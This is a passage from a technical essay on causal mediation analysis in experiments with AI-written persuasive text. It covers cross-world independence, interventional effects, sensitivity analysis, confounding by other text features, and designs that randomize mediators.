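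This problem is worse for conversations than for fixed texts. In *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Adriane Fresh and Aiden Shin imagine an experiment on whether incivility affects attitudes to democratic institutions. The experimenters randomly assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist calms the chatbot down and the conversation becomes fairly civil, while the troll insults it and the conversation gets much worse. Researchers who then compare civil with uncivil conversations are partly comparing therapists with trolls, who probably already had different views of democracy.

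Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish between several things that a researcher might mean by the effect of a conversation:

| Possible cause | Example | What researchers need to estimate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Being put in the "uncivil" condition | Random assignment |
| Policy, the rules by which the AI writes | A system prompt that asks for incivility | Random assignment, and a system that does not change as it learns from other conversations |
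| Opening message | An insulting first line | Random choice of the first line |
| Single later message | An insult on the fourth turn | A next message that is as good as random given the conversation so far |
| Realized feature | How uncivil the conversation was overall | No unmeasured trait that affects both the feature and the outcome, and no other influential feature that varies with it |

The persuasion experiments randomized an assignment or a policy, so their estimates of total effects are well supported. Their mediators, however, are realized features, such as the number of words in a conversation, and estimating the effects of these features requires the strongest assumptions in the table. Even choosing the opening message at random identifies only the effect of the whole message, not the effect of its civility, because an uncivil message may differ in other ways.

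Fresh and Shin worry that a reader's hidden traits could influence a chatbot's later messages even after researchers adjust for the conversation so far. This seems too pessimistic for a chatbot without a memory of the user, because it receives only its prompt and the transcript. Given those, chance alone determines which of its possible replies it writes. In practice, though, almost every transcript is unique, so researchers have to compare conversations that are only similar on some summary, such as a civility score. That summary may omit something that affects both the next message and the outcome.

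Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing the AI's message at a chosen turn, which identifies the effect of that message. They also consider using random assignment as an instrument for a realized feature. The researcher attributes the whole effect of assignment to the feature and divides it by the change that assignment causes in the feature. This avoids bias from unmeasured causes of both the feature and the outcome, but it requires that assignment affect the outcome only through that feature. In a mediation analysis, this would mean assuming that the direct effect is zero, when the researcher is often trying to find out whether it is.

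### Outcomes from two incompatible conditions

The fourth assumption is the most controversial. It requires Y(1,m), how someone would respond to Claude, to be independent of M(0), what a human would have written to the same person. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to different possible worlds. Nobody can observe both in one person, so no experiment can check whether they are related. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical" for this reason.

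Researchers often justify the cross-world independence assumption by arguing that the treatment doesn't change any confounder of the mediator and outcome. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows that this isn't enough. In its example, knee surgery is the treatment, walking speed is the mediator and quality of life is the outcome. A hypothetical gene slows people's walking if they don't have surgery and increases scarring if they do. The scarring reduces their quality of life but not their speed. Among people who had surgery, the gene has no effect on walking speed. Among people who didn't, it affects quality of life only through walking speed. So neither group has ordinary confounding, but the gene still links M(0) to Y(1,m).

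Something similar could happen in the quiz. Suppose half of the quiz takers use chatbots every day and send curt replies. Humans write 10 words to these daily users and 30 to everyone else, while Claude writes 70 words on average to both groups. Each word from Claude adds 0.1 points of compliance for daily users and 0.3 for the others, but daily use doesn't affect how people respond to humans.

If Claude wrote as much to each person as a human would, its words would add (10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.3)/2 = 5 points on average. The mediation formula instead multiplies the average length by the average effect per word, which gives 20 × 0.2 = 4. Claude's usual 70 words add 14 points on average, so the true indirect effect is 14 − 5 = 9 points, while the formula gives 14 − 4 = 10. The error is small here, but a larger sample would not reduce it, and it could not be detected from the data.

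Researchers can instead drop the fourth assumption and calculate the range of indirect effects that remain possible. Andrews and Didelez give bounds for the case where treatment, mediator and outcome each take only two values. In the maximizer example above, the hybrid outcome could then be anywhere from 42% to 82%, instead of exactly 64.4%, and the indirect effect anywhere from −14 to +26 points. This range would be just as wide with an infinite sample, so it isn't a confidence interval. The estimate of 3.6 points therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can test.

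Researchers can also replace the assumption with a different one, that the treatment and mediator do not interact on average, even among people who would have had the same M(0). Miles proves that the natural indirect effect then equals the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. The new assumption fails for the daily chatbot users, because the relationship between words and compliance depends on who is writing. It may also fail in the quiz, where people seemed to hold errors against Claude more than against humans. Imai and colleagues note that other researchers have called a similar assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

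### Confounders that the treatment changes

Measuring a confounder usually solves the problem, but not if the treatment changes the confounder. Suppose Claude makes quiz takers more engaged, and engagement leads to both longer messages and more compliance. If researchers leave engagement out of the regression, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of engagement. If they include it, they can estimate the effect of length correctly but still can't calculate the hybrid outcome.

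Y(1,M(0)) involves two levels of engagement. The person responds with the engagement Claude produces, while the message has the length a human would have written, which depends on the engagement a human produces. These levels are probably correlated, since some people are more engaged than others whoever they talk to. But each person talks to only one persuader, so the data don't show how strongly. Andrews and Didelez explain that natural effects are therefore not identified in general, even when researchers measure the confounder perfectly.

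This seriously limits research on conversations, because the reader's replies are probably the most important confounders, and the persuader influences every reply after the opening message.

### Interventional effects and their critics

Many statisticians now avoid the problem by estimating a different quantity. An interventional indirect effect doesn't ask how many maximizers a particular person's human persuader would have used. Instead, it gives each person a number drawn at random from the numbers that people with similar covariates would receive. If G(1) is a draw from Claude's distribution and G(0) is a draw from the human distribution, then:

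interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1,G(1))] − E[Y(1,G(0))]

Because the draw is random, it has no connection with how the person would respond, and the researcher doesn't need cross-world independence. The researcher can also adjust for a confounder that the treatment changes. If L is engagement, the formula is:

Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | T=1, l, m] × P(l | T=1) × (P(m | T=1) − P(m | T=0))

Without such a confounder, this becomes the ordinary mediation formula. The same number can therefore be an estimate of either effect, depending on which assumptions the researcher accepts.

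Miles objects that an interventional effect can be nonzero when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose that half of the quiz takers are listeners and half are sceptics, and nothing measured before the chat distinguishes them. A maximizer raises a listener's compliance by 20 points, but Claude and humans use maximizers with the same 20% of listeners. Claude uses them with 80% of sceptics and humans use them with 20%, but maximizers have no effect on sceptics. Replacing the human with Claude therefore changes nobody's answer through maximizers, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

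Over all chats, however, Claude uses maximizers 50% of the time and humans 20%. Drawing from Claude's distribution instead of the human one gives maximizers to an additional 30% of the listeners, which raises the listeners' average compliance by 6 points and overall average compliance by 3. This 3-point increase is the interventional indirect effect. In Miles's counterexample, this effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

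VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop these effects, argued in 2017 that this would happen only in "extremely unusual settings", because there must be no overlap between the people whose mediator changes and the people whom the mediator affects. Miles replies that excluding such cases is a further assumption. Even if the two groups overlap, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. This seems a fair objection to using the effect as evidence of a mechanism, though the listeners and sceptics are an extreme case.

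Interventional effects can still be useful for decisions. A developer can't find out how many maximizers each user's human adviser would have written, but could train a model to match the distribution in human advice. The interventional effect describes the result of that change. But the direct and indirect interventional effects don't generally add up to the ordinary total effect, so a proportion mediated calculated from them can have a different denominator. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) lists many papers that call interventional effects "analogous" to natural ones, which can lead readers to confuse the two.

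Interventional effects do not remove ordinary confounding either. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* uses an interventional effect because disease severity probably influences both pain and medical spending, but it has no measurements of severity and acknowledges that this choice does not adjust for it. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) tries instead to keep the natural effects. It describes conditions under which they are averages of quantities that each involve only one possible world, but these conditions require a trait, fixed before treatment, that captures how susceptible each person is.

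### How strong would a confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis calculates how far the estimate would move if a confounder of a given strength existed. Let Z be an unmeasured trait that people had before the experiment. One more unit of Z raises the mediator by g and the outcome by h. In a linear model, the regression then gives:

estimated b = true b + g × h × Var(Z) / Var(M | T)

Within each treatment group, texts with one more unit of the mediator go to people who have, on average, g × Var(Z) / Var(M | T) more of the trait. Each unit of the trait raises the outcome by h, and the regression's estimate of the mediator's effect wrongly includes the resulting increase.

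In an earlier example, an AI persuader made 4 more claims per conversation than a human. Each claim seemed to add 1.5 points of compliance, so the indirect effect was 6 points out of a total effect of 8. The number of claims had a variance of 4 within each group. Suppose that curious readers draw out more claims and are also easier to persuade. If curiosity has a variance of 1, and each unit of it adds 1 claim (g) and directly adds 3 points of compliance (h), the bias is 1 × 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points per claim. The true effect of a claim is then 0.75 points, and the indirect effect is 3 points instead of 6.

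Researchers rarely know g and h, so Imai and colleagues combine them into one number, ρ (rho). This is the correlation between the error terms of the mediator equation and the outcome equation. It is zero under sequential ignorability, and positive if the omitted traits push the mediator and outcome in the same direction. For any ρ, the indirect effect is:

a × (σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

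Here, within treatment groups, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the outcome and the mediator, and r is the correlation between the two variables. The indirect effect is zero when ρ = r, so researchers can find the critical value of ρ without trying other values.

In the example, σ₂ is 2. If σ₁ is 10 points, then r = 1.5 × 2/10 = 0.3, and the formula gives:

| ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
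|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.9 | −1.9 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | −2.3 | 10.3 |

Whether ρ could be as large as 0.3 is easier to judge in terms of explained variance. If a single trait causes the correlation, ρ² is the product of two shares: the share of the mediator's unexplained variance that the trait accounts for, and the same share for the outcome. A trait that accounts for 30% of each would therefore give a ρ of 0.3 and eliminate the indirect effect. Curiosity accounts for 25% of the unexplained variance in claims and about 10% of that in compliance, so it gives a ρ of about 0.16.

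Researchers can't estimate ρ from the data, because least squares always makes the residuals of the outcome equation uncorrelated with the mediator, however much confounding there is. Imai and colleagues prove that without the assumption about the mediator, the data are compatible with any ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size. Researchers must therefore judge which values of ρ are plausible from what they know about the subject.

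Imai and colleagues do this for an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report made public order seem more important, which reduced tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. This indirect effect disappears only at ρ = −0.68, which would require a very strong confounder.

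Whether a confounder could explain the result also depends on the sign of ρ. The obvious confounder is political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so correcting for it would make the indirect effect larger. Only a trait that increased concern for public order and reduced tolerance for the Klan could explain the result away.

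Other estimates are much more fragile. In an Australian study of bushfires and the supply of doctors, *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, the indirect effects reached zero at a ρ of about 0.10, and their confidence intervals included zero even assuming no confounding.

### E-values and other measures

Medical researchers often report an E-value instead, which measures a confounder's strength in risk ratios. If RR is the indirect effect expressed as a ratio, then:

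E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In a German study of education and health, *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, the E-value for women was 1.92. To explain away the indirect effect, an unmeasured confounder would need a risk ratio of about 1.92 with both the mediators and physical health, beyond the measured covariates. In the maximizer example, the indirect effect is a ratio of 68/64.4, or 1.056, so the E-value is only 1.30.

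E-values are easy to calculate and don't require a linear model, but a single number can't describe a confounder that is strongly related to compliance and only weakly to wording. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) keeps the two strengths separate and makes no assumptions about the kind of confounder. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) also allows the strength of confounding to vary with the value of the mediator. This could be useful for text if, for instance, very long chats happen mainly with unusual readers.

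### Applying it to language model studies

Salvi et al., Wu et al. and Liu et al. each caution against a simple causal reading of their mediation results. These warnings are appropriate, but readers can't tell from them whether a weak confounder could overturn the results.

We can estimate the ρ at which the indirect effect of length disappears in the quiz experiment. In the model with length as the only mediator, b is about 2.1 times its standard error, with 697 quiz takers. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 between length and compliance within treatment groups, so the indirect effect of 6.5 points disappears when ρ reaches only about that value. A trait that accounted for 8% of the unexplained variance in both length and compliance would be enough to remove the effect, and uncertainty about the answers could plausibly account for that much.

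The error could also go the other way. If persuaders kept writing when people resisted, ρ would be negative. At −0.08, the indirect effect would be about 13 points, more than Claude's entire advantage.

A larger sample would not make a result like this more robust. A barely significant path has a critical ρ of about 2/√n, which is 0.08 with 700 people and 0.02 with 10,000. In a large sample, even a very small correlation can be significant, and a very weak confounder can be enough to produce it.

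Even a high critical ρ would not rule out confounders that the persuader changes during the chat, such as the reader's growing interest or irritation. The method of Imai and colleagues covers only traits that people had before the treatment, such as curiosity or prior knowledge.

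## Separating one feature of a text from the others

In a mediation analysis of text, the rest of the text can confound the effect of any single feature, as readers' traits can. A longer answer has room for more claims, more caveats and more confident words. If claims persuade people, length will also look persuasive, and so will any word that tends to appear in answers with many claims. Replacing one persuader or prompt with another changes all of these features at once.

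### When one feature causes another

The parallel model assumes that no mediator causes another, which is rarely true of text. Suppose an AI persuader writes 100 more words per conversation than a human does. Every 100 words add 3 claims, and the AI makes 1 more claim for other reasons, so it makes 4 more claims than the human. Each claim raises compliance by 1 percentage point, and each 100 words raise it by another point regardless of their content. The AI also has a direct effect of 2 points.

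*Robust Mediation Analysis* (2022) calls this a serial model and distinguishes three indirect paths:

- persuader → length → compliance: 1 × 1 = 1 point
- persuader → claims → compliance: 1 × 1 = 1 point
- persuader → length → claims → compliance: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 points

If the AI wrote only as much as a human, the effects through the first and third paths would disappear, a drop of 4 points. But a parallel model estimates an effect of 1 point through length and 4 through claims, because its equation for claims leaves out length.

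Suppose instead that claims cause length. The AI makes 4 more claims than a human, and each claim takes 25 words, which accounts for all of the extra length. If the AI made only as many claims as a human, it would lose all 5 points. With normally distributed variables and suitable variances (1 for length in hundreds of words and 12 for claims, within each group), the two causal accounts produce the same data. The parallel model attributes 1 point to length and 4 to claims in both cases, and no statistical test can distinguish them.

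Fitting a separate model for each feature again counts some of the influence twice, giving 4 points for length and 5 for claims out of a total effect of 7. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) explains that researchers can still estimate the joint effect by treating the linked features as a single block. In the example, this gives the correct joint effect of 5 points under either explanation. The paper also warns that if the features share an unmeasured cause, such as the persuader's knowledge of the subject, researchers can't determine the effect of each one from the data alone.

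The problem is even harder without linear equations. According to *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025), isolating the path through one of several linked mediators requires restrictive assumptions, because it involves outcomes with another mediator in two different states. In the first story, the treatment changes length, which confounds the relationship between claims and compliance, so the same difficulty arises as with a reader's engagement. The number of indirect paths also grows quickly, since a serial model with k mediators has 2ᵏ − 1 of them, or 3 for two features and 511 for nine.

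### Natural and isolated effects

Researchers who study text and causation usually treat a linguistic feature as the cause and ask how it affects readers. That effect corresponds to the arrow from mediator to outcome in a mediation analysis, so their work applies directly to the coefficient b.

They have found that "the effect of a feature" can mean two things. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the natural effect as the difference in response between texts with the feature and texts without it, when each kind of text keeps its usual other features. Optimistic texts tend to express positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes some of the effect of positive emotion. The isolated effect is the effect of optimism alone. (This use of "natural" has nothing to do with natural direct and indirect effects.)

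Suppose that 80% of messages with a maximizer also cite a statistic, compared with 20% of messages without a maximizer. Suppose also that a maximizer adds 1 point of compliance and a statistic adds 10. The isolated effect of a maximizer is then 1 point, but its natural effect is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 points, because messages with a maximizer cite a statistic more often.

In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues prefer the natural effect, because optimism without positive emotion is rare and its effect would be hard to interpret. Their later paper, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025), gives a reason to want the isolated effect. AI-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, so someone deciding whether to correct the errors, remove the inflammatory language or do both needs to know what each contributes.

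The isolated effect also depends on which texts we average over. For example, a maximizer might add 3 points to messages with a statistic and nothing to the others. If 80% of the messages that contain maximizers have a statistic, the isolated effect among those messages is 2.4 points. If only half of all messages have a statistic, the effect averaged over all messages is 1.5 points.

A model with a single mediator estimates something close to a natural effect. A model with parallel mediators comes closer to an isolated effect, but it separates a feature only from the others that the researcher measured. The isolated effect of maximizers predicts the result of banning them only if writers would simply delete the words.

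### What the writer intends and what the reader perceives

A writer and a reader can also judge the same feature differently. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three versions of a property such as politeness in a complaint: what the writer intends, what the reader perceives, and the label that a word list or classifier assigns. An experimenter could tell writers to be polite, but only the politeness that readers perceive can affect how quickly those readers respond.

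Pryzant and colleagues prove that the effect of the property a writer intends equals the effect of the property readers perceive if three conditions hold. The text must contain everything that confounds the perceived property with the response, readers must perceive what writers intended, and texts with any given combination of other features must sometimes have the property and sometimes lack it. The second condition could easily fail for AI persuaders. If a developer asks for confident messages, the model may write "totally" and "completely", which some readers may take as signs of a sales pitch.

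Labelling errors then shrink the estimated effect. Let ε₀ be the chance that readers don't perceive the property in a text labelled as having it, and ε₁ the chance that they do perceive it in a text labelled as lacking it. If these chances and the effect are the same for all texts:

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

If the labels have error rates of 10% and 20%, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 7. The sign stays correct if the labels are better than chance and the property never helps in some texts while hurting in others. But this holds only if the researcher adjusts for the rest of the text. Pryzant and colleagues show that the bias can otherwise be arbitrarily large.

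### The confounder trap

To adjust for the rest of a text, a researcher has to summarise it. One option is a set of word-category scores, such as those from LIWC. Another is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's content and style. A richer summary predicts readers' responses better. It also makes it harder to find texts that match on the summary but differ in the feature. In the 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues call this the trade-off between fidelity and overlap, and propose a measure that combines the two:

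robustness value = |estimated effect| / (σ × ν)

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the response, and ν is the typical size of the weights that make texts with and without the feature comparable. These weights become very large when the summary nearly determines whether the feature is present. The robustness value measures how much information about the response and the weights the summary could omit before the estimate might have the wrong sign.

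For example, the estimated effect might be 3 points and σ 30 points. If the feature is equally likely to be present or absent whatever the summary, ν is 2 and the robustness value is 0.05. If the probability that the feature is present, given the summary, is always either 2% or 98%, ν rises to about 7.1 and the robustness value falls to 0.014.

Lin and colleagues tested several summaries on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial as the benchmark. MPNet, a rich embedding, had far worse overlap than the other summaries. Compressing it to 200 numbers moved the estimate from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. But the confidence intervals for all the isolated estimates included both zero and the trial result, so this is weak evidence about which summary is best.

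*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains why overlap fails so easily. In the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!", the kind of product is a confounder, since books and films may differ in both sales and reviews. The words "loved" and "hated" are the treatment. An embedding of the whole review contains both the confounder and the treatment, so adjusting for it requires positive and negative reviews that use the same sentiment words, and there are none.

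They also prove a limit on the overlap that remains. If the best possible classifier detects the treatment from the summary with error rate R, then at most a share R/α of the texts can have a chance of treatment between α and 1 − α. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of texts have a chance between 10% and 90%, and comparisons for the other texts rely on extrapolation.

They address this by hiding the words that define the treatment before computing the summary, which turns the reviews into "I [MASK] this book!" and "I [MASK] this movie!". In 1,000 simulated datasets with a true effect of 0.5, the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.110 on average. Adjusting for topics computed from the full text gave 99.98% of documents a chance of treatment below 10% or above 90%. Masking reduced that share to 1.7% and lowered the bias of a regression estimate from 0.019 to 0.009.

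The simulations also included a method that erases every linear trace of the treatment from the summary. Its bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. Confounders are by definition related to the treatment, so the method erases them too.

This result casts doubt on a different remedy, proposed by Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They generated texts while strengthening one internal feature of a language model to varying degrees. They acknowledge that this is likely to change other features of the text, which they must then adjust for. They could tell almost perfectly from ordinary embeddings whether the chosen feature was strong or weak, so they predicted each number in the embedding from the feature's strength, subtracted the prediction and adjusted for what was left.

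In the example with statistics, this method would subtract 0.8 from the statistics variable in messages with a maximizer and 0.2 in messages without one. The two groups would then have equal averages, and a linear regression would return the natural effect of 7 points instead of the isolated effect of 1. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias of their approach is at most 2Lδ, where L is how strongly the response depends on other features and δ is how much those features still differ between comparable texts. But subtracting the prediction does not make δ small. In their simulations, the method performs much better than raw embeddings, but they generated the simulated responses from the adjusted embeddings, which favours the method.

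Neubrander and colleagues also applied masking to 8,000 complaints to an American consumer finance agency. Complaints with many hedges were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely response than confident ones. Adjusting with masking reduced the difference to 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. They conclude that hedging has no effect, but this interval includes the original 3.3-point difference.

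Using an embedding to control for a text's other features is more of a problem in mediation analysis of AI text, because the outcome equation contains both the mediator and the treatment, and the embedding could reveal either. If it reveals whether Claude or a human wrote a message, no comparable messages remain for estimating the direct effect. Masking also works only for features that consist of identifiable words, such as "perhaps". It can't hide length, because every word contributes to it.

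### AI teammates with different personalities

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how these problems affect a parallel model with many features. In the study, 905 people joined teams of three for a ten-minute text chat, in which they ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some teams were entirely human, while others had one or two undisclosed AI members. Each AI member had either a supportive persona, which encouraged and agreed, or a contrarian one, which questioned and objected. People correctly identified AI teammates only 31% of the time.

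The mediation analysis covers the teams with AI members. The treatment is the share of a team's AI members that were contrarian (0, ½ or 1). The mediators are nine LIWC scores computed from the AI's messages. One outcome is psychological safety, which participants rated in a questionnaire with items such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". The other is discussion quality, which two people rated without knowing which teams included AI.

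Yan and colleagues adjusted each LIWC score for the average length of the AI's messages. A similar adjustment in the quiz experiment would have removed much of what distinguished Claude from humans, but here the two personas wrote messages of similar length. The effects below are in standard deviations and compare teams whose AI members were all contrarian with teams whose AI members were all supportive.

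| Feature of the AI's messages | Change in the feature | Indirect effect on safety | Indirect effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clout (language of status and confidence) | −1.46 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| Tone (positive rather than negative) | −1.73 | 0.193 | 0.067 |
| Positive emotion | −1.61 | −0.161 | −0.415 |
| Negative emotion | 0.67 | −0.028 | −0.051 |
| Prosocial language | −1.11 | −0.077 | 0.052 |
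| Politeness | −1.05 | 0.024 | −0.093 |
| Conflict | 0.52 | −0.062 | 0.001 |
| Moralising | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Communication | −0.60 | −0.018 | 0.126 |
| All nine features | | −0.089 | −0.254 |
| Direct effect | | −0.559 | −0.886 |

The intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole teams, since members of the same team are not independent. Only three individual paths have intervals that exclude zero: conflict for safety, and positive emotion and communication for quality. The total indirect effect is 14% of the total effect for safety (p = 0.473) and 22% for quality (p = 0.054), and neither is significant.

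Yan and colleagues applied a Holm correction for multiple tests across the two outcomes but not across the nine paths. This correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The path through conflict has a p-value of 0.014, which would become 0.126 with a correction for nine tests. The two significant paths for quality would remain significant. In one figure caption, Yan and colleagues attribute the effect on safety to "lower conflict language", but contrarian AI members used more conflict language.

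Tone and positive emotion nearly coincide, so the regression probably can't separate their effects, and an error in one estimate produces an opposite error in the other. For safety, the estimates are +0.193 for the path through tone and −0.161 for the path through positive emotion, which together contribute only +0.03. Taken literally, they would mean that people felt safer because the contrarian AI's tone was less positive, and less safe because it expressed less positive emotion. The standard error of the path through tone alone (0.156) is larger than that of all nine paths combined (0.129), which also suggests that the errors offset each other.

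Yan and colleagues checked for this problem with variance inflation factors. The factor for a feature is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other features predict. Tone had the highest factor, 5.61, so the other eight features predict 82% of its variation. The standard error of its coefficient is therefore about 2.4 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Yan and colleagues consider the problem limited because the factor is below the usual threshold of 10.

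But they calculated the factors from the nine features alone, while the outcome equation also includes the persona. Persona, task and number of AI members explain 64% of the variation in tone, which leaves relatively little variation for estimating tone's effect. A low factor also doesn't show that a feature's effect is unconfounded, because it measures only the loss of precision. The factor would be the same whether tone caused positive emotion, positive emotion caused tone, or the persona caused both.

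The path to quality through positive emotion is large and precise enough to survive these objections, but it has another weakness. The raters scored transcripts that included the AI's own messages, and in over half of these teams two of the three members were AI. An encouraging message such as "Great idea, let's build on that" raises the positive emotion score and may also raise the collaboration rating, even if no human reacts to it. Psychological safety doesn't have this problem because the human participants reported it themselves, and the total indirect effect on it is close to zero.

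The large direct effect of contrarian AI on safety probably includes much language that the nine word lists don't capture. A message like "Why would we need the compass if we're staying put?" challenges a teammate without using any words for conflict or negative emotion. Yan and colleagues infer that contrarian AI reduced safety mainly through "non-linguistic or unmeasured relational processes", such as disrupted turn-taking. The non-linguistic explanation seems unlikely because every AI member followed the same timing rule, checking the chat about every 25 seconds and posting with a probability of 50%, so the instructions differed only in what the AI should write.

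### The meaning of a question and its wording

Some features can't be separated even in principle. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models answer a question using its meaning or only its wording. In their diagram, the question affects the answer through both, so meaning and wording are parallel mediators, but they call the path through meaning the direct effect and only the path through wording the indirect effect.

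Separating the paths requires the model's answer to a question that keeps its original meaning but has the wording it would have had if the meaning had changed. No such question exists, because changing the wording in this way also changes the meaning. For example, "What is 10 times 20?" can't mean "What is 50 times 20?" Han and colleagues state that their setting satisfies the overlap condition, but this is hard to reconcile with their account of why the effects can't be estimated.

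One way to approximate the separate effects of meaning and wording is to compare two edits to questions that a model answers correctly. The first edit changes both meaning and wording, for example by masking the number 50. The second changes only the wording, for example by masking "is". The share of answers that change after the second edit approximates the effect of wording. Subtracting that share from the share that change after the first edit approximates the effect of meaning. If a model changes 90% of its answers when a number is masked and 15% when "is" is masked, the estimated effects are 75 percentage points for meaning and 15 for wording.

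Han and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families on five tasks in arithmetic, logic and common sense. The effect of meaning was positive for most models and increased with accuracy. GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning. The open models were more sensitive to wording, although less so as they got larger.

Part of the link with accuracy may come from guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model that guesses gets half the questions right and changes its answers equally often after either edit, so the estimated effect of meaning on its answers is zero. That estimate is correct, but it means the measure partly duplicates accuracy.

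The approximation also assumes that the two edits disturb the wording equally. "What <mask> 50 times 20?" is still easy to read, whereas "What is <mask> times 20?" is no longer a complete question. If the edit that changes the meaning disrupts the wording more than the edit that preserves it, the subtraction removes too little of the effect of wording, and the rest is counted as an effect of meaning.

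## Testing a mediator by changing it

Most of the estimates so far compare texts that happened to differ in a feature. A researcher can instead change the feature at random. If a coin toss decides whether an AI makes 5 claims or 30, the reader's curiosity can't have caused the difference. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) show in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, an experiment that randomizes the treatment but not the mediator can't reveal even the sign of the indirect effect without further assumptions, because the range of possible values always includes zero.

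Bullock, Green and Ha, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), warned that even experiments that manipulate a mediator can't overcome certain threats. One is that the manipulation may change other mediators too. This is hard to avoid with text. A model told to make more factual claims will probably also write more, cite more numbers and ask the reader fewer questions.

In a fundraising experiment, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. People who talked to Claude gave 10.8 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional canvassers. They also rated Claude higher on all seven persuasive strategies in a questionnaire, including the six that the prompt didn't mention. The gap was 10.3 points for the requested strategy and 15.0 points for one of the others,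 helping people plan how to act. Some of the higher ratings may come from a generally good impression of Claude, but the prompt didn't limit the perceived difference to one strategy.

### What each design identifies

| Design | What the researcher randomizes | What the experiment identifies | What must also hold to isolate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that push a feature up or down | The instruction to the model | The instruction's effects on the feature and on readers | The instruction affects readers only through the feature |
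| Rewriting | Whether readers see the original or an edited text | The effect of the edit | The edit changes nothing else that readers respond to |
| Cap | Whether the model writes freely or under a limit | The effect of the limit | The limit changes only the feature |
| Parallel design | The persuader for everyone, and also the level of the feature for some people | The total effect and the controlled direct effect at each level | Readers respond to an imposed level as they would to a natural one |

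Rewriting gives the researcher the most control, but it rarely changes only one thing. Deleting "The scheme cost £40 million" removes a claim and also shortens the message. Replacing it with "The scheme cost a great deal" preserves the length but makes the writer sound vaguer. Researchers can check for such side effects with a placebo edit, which rephrases the message but keeps every claim. If readers respond to the placebo too, part of the apparent effect of claims comes from the rewriting.

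None of the first three designs gives an indirect effect by itself. One experiment might show that the AI makes more claims than a human, and another that claims persuade people. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto explain that multiplying the two effects can give the wrong sign if the effects differ between people. Suppose half of readers are sceptics. The AI makes 6 more claims to them than a human would, and each claim lowers their compliance by 1 point. The other half are trusting. The AI makes 2 fewer claims to them, and each claim raises their compliance by 2 points. On average, the AI makes 2 more claims and each claim raises compliance by half a point, so the product is +1 point. The true indirect effect is −6 points for the sceptics and −4 for the trusting readers, or −5 on average.

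The parallel design combines the two experiments by splitting participants at random into two halves. In one half, the researcher varies only the persuader, which gives the total effect. In the other, the researcher also sets the number of claims, which gives the controlled direct effect. If the AI's advantage is 8 points when both persuaders write naturally and 3 points when they make the same number of claims, the indirect effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points.

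As before, this subtraction requires that the effect of claims not depend on who makes them, and this must hold for each reader, not just on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the average interaction is zero and the formula gives an indirect effect of zero, but the true indirect effect is 100 percentage points. Without the assumption, the parallel design still narrows the range of possible indirect effects and can sometimes show whether the effect is positive or negative.

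They also describe a crossover design, in which each person experiences both treatments and the experimenter holds the mediator in the second round at its value from the first. For this to work, readers would have to respond to the second persuader as if they had never met the first, which is unlikely if the first conversation changed their minds.

When researchers can nudge a mediator but not set it directly, they can use an encouragement design, which randomizes the nudge. The results then describe only the cases in which the nudge changes the mediator. A prompt asking for more facts is such a nudge, so its results mostly describe models that follow the prompt.

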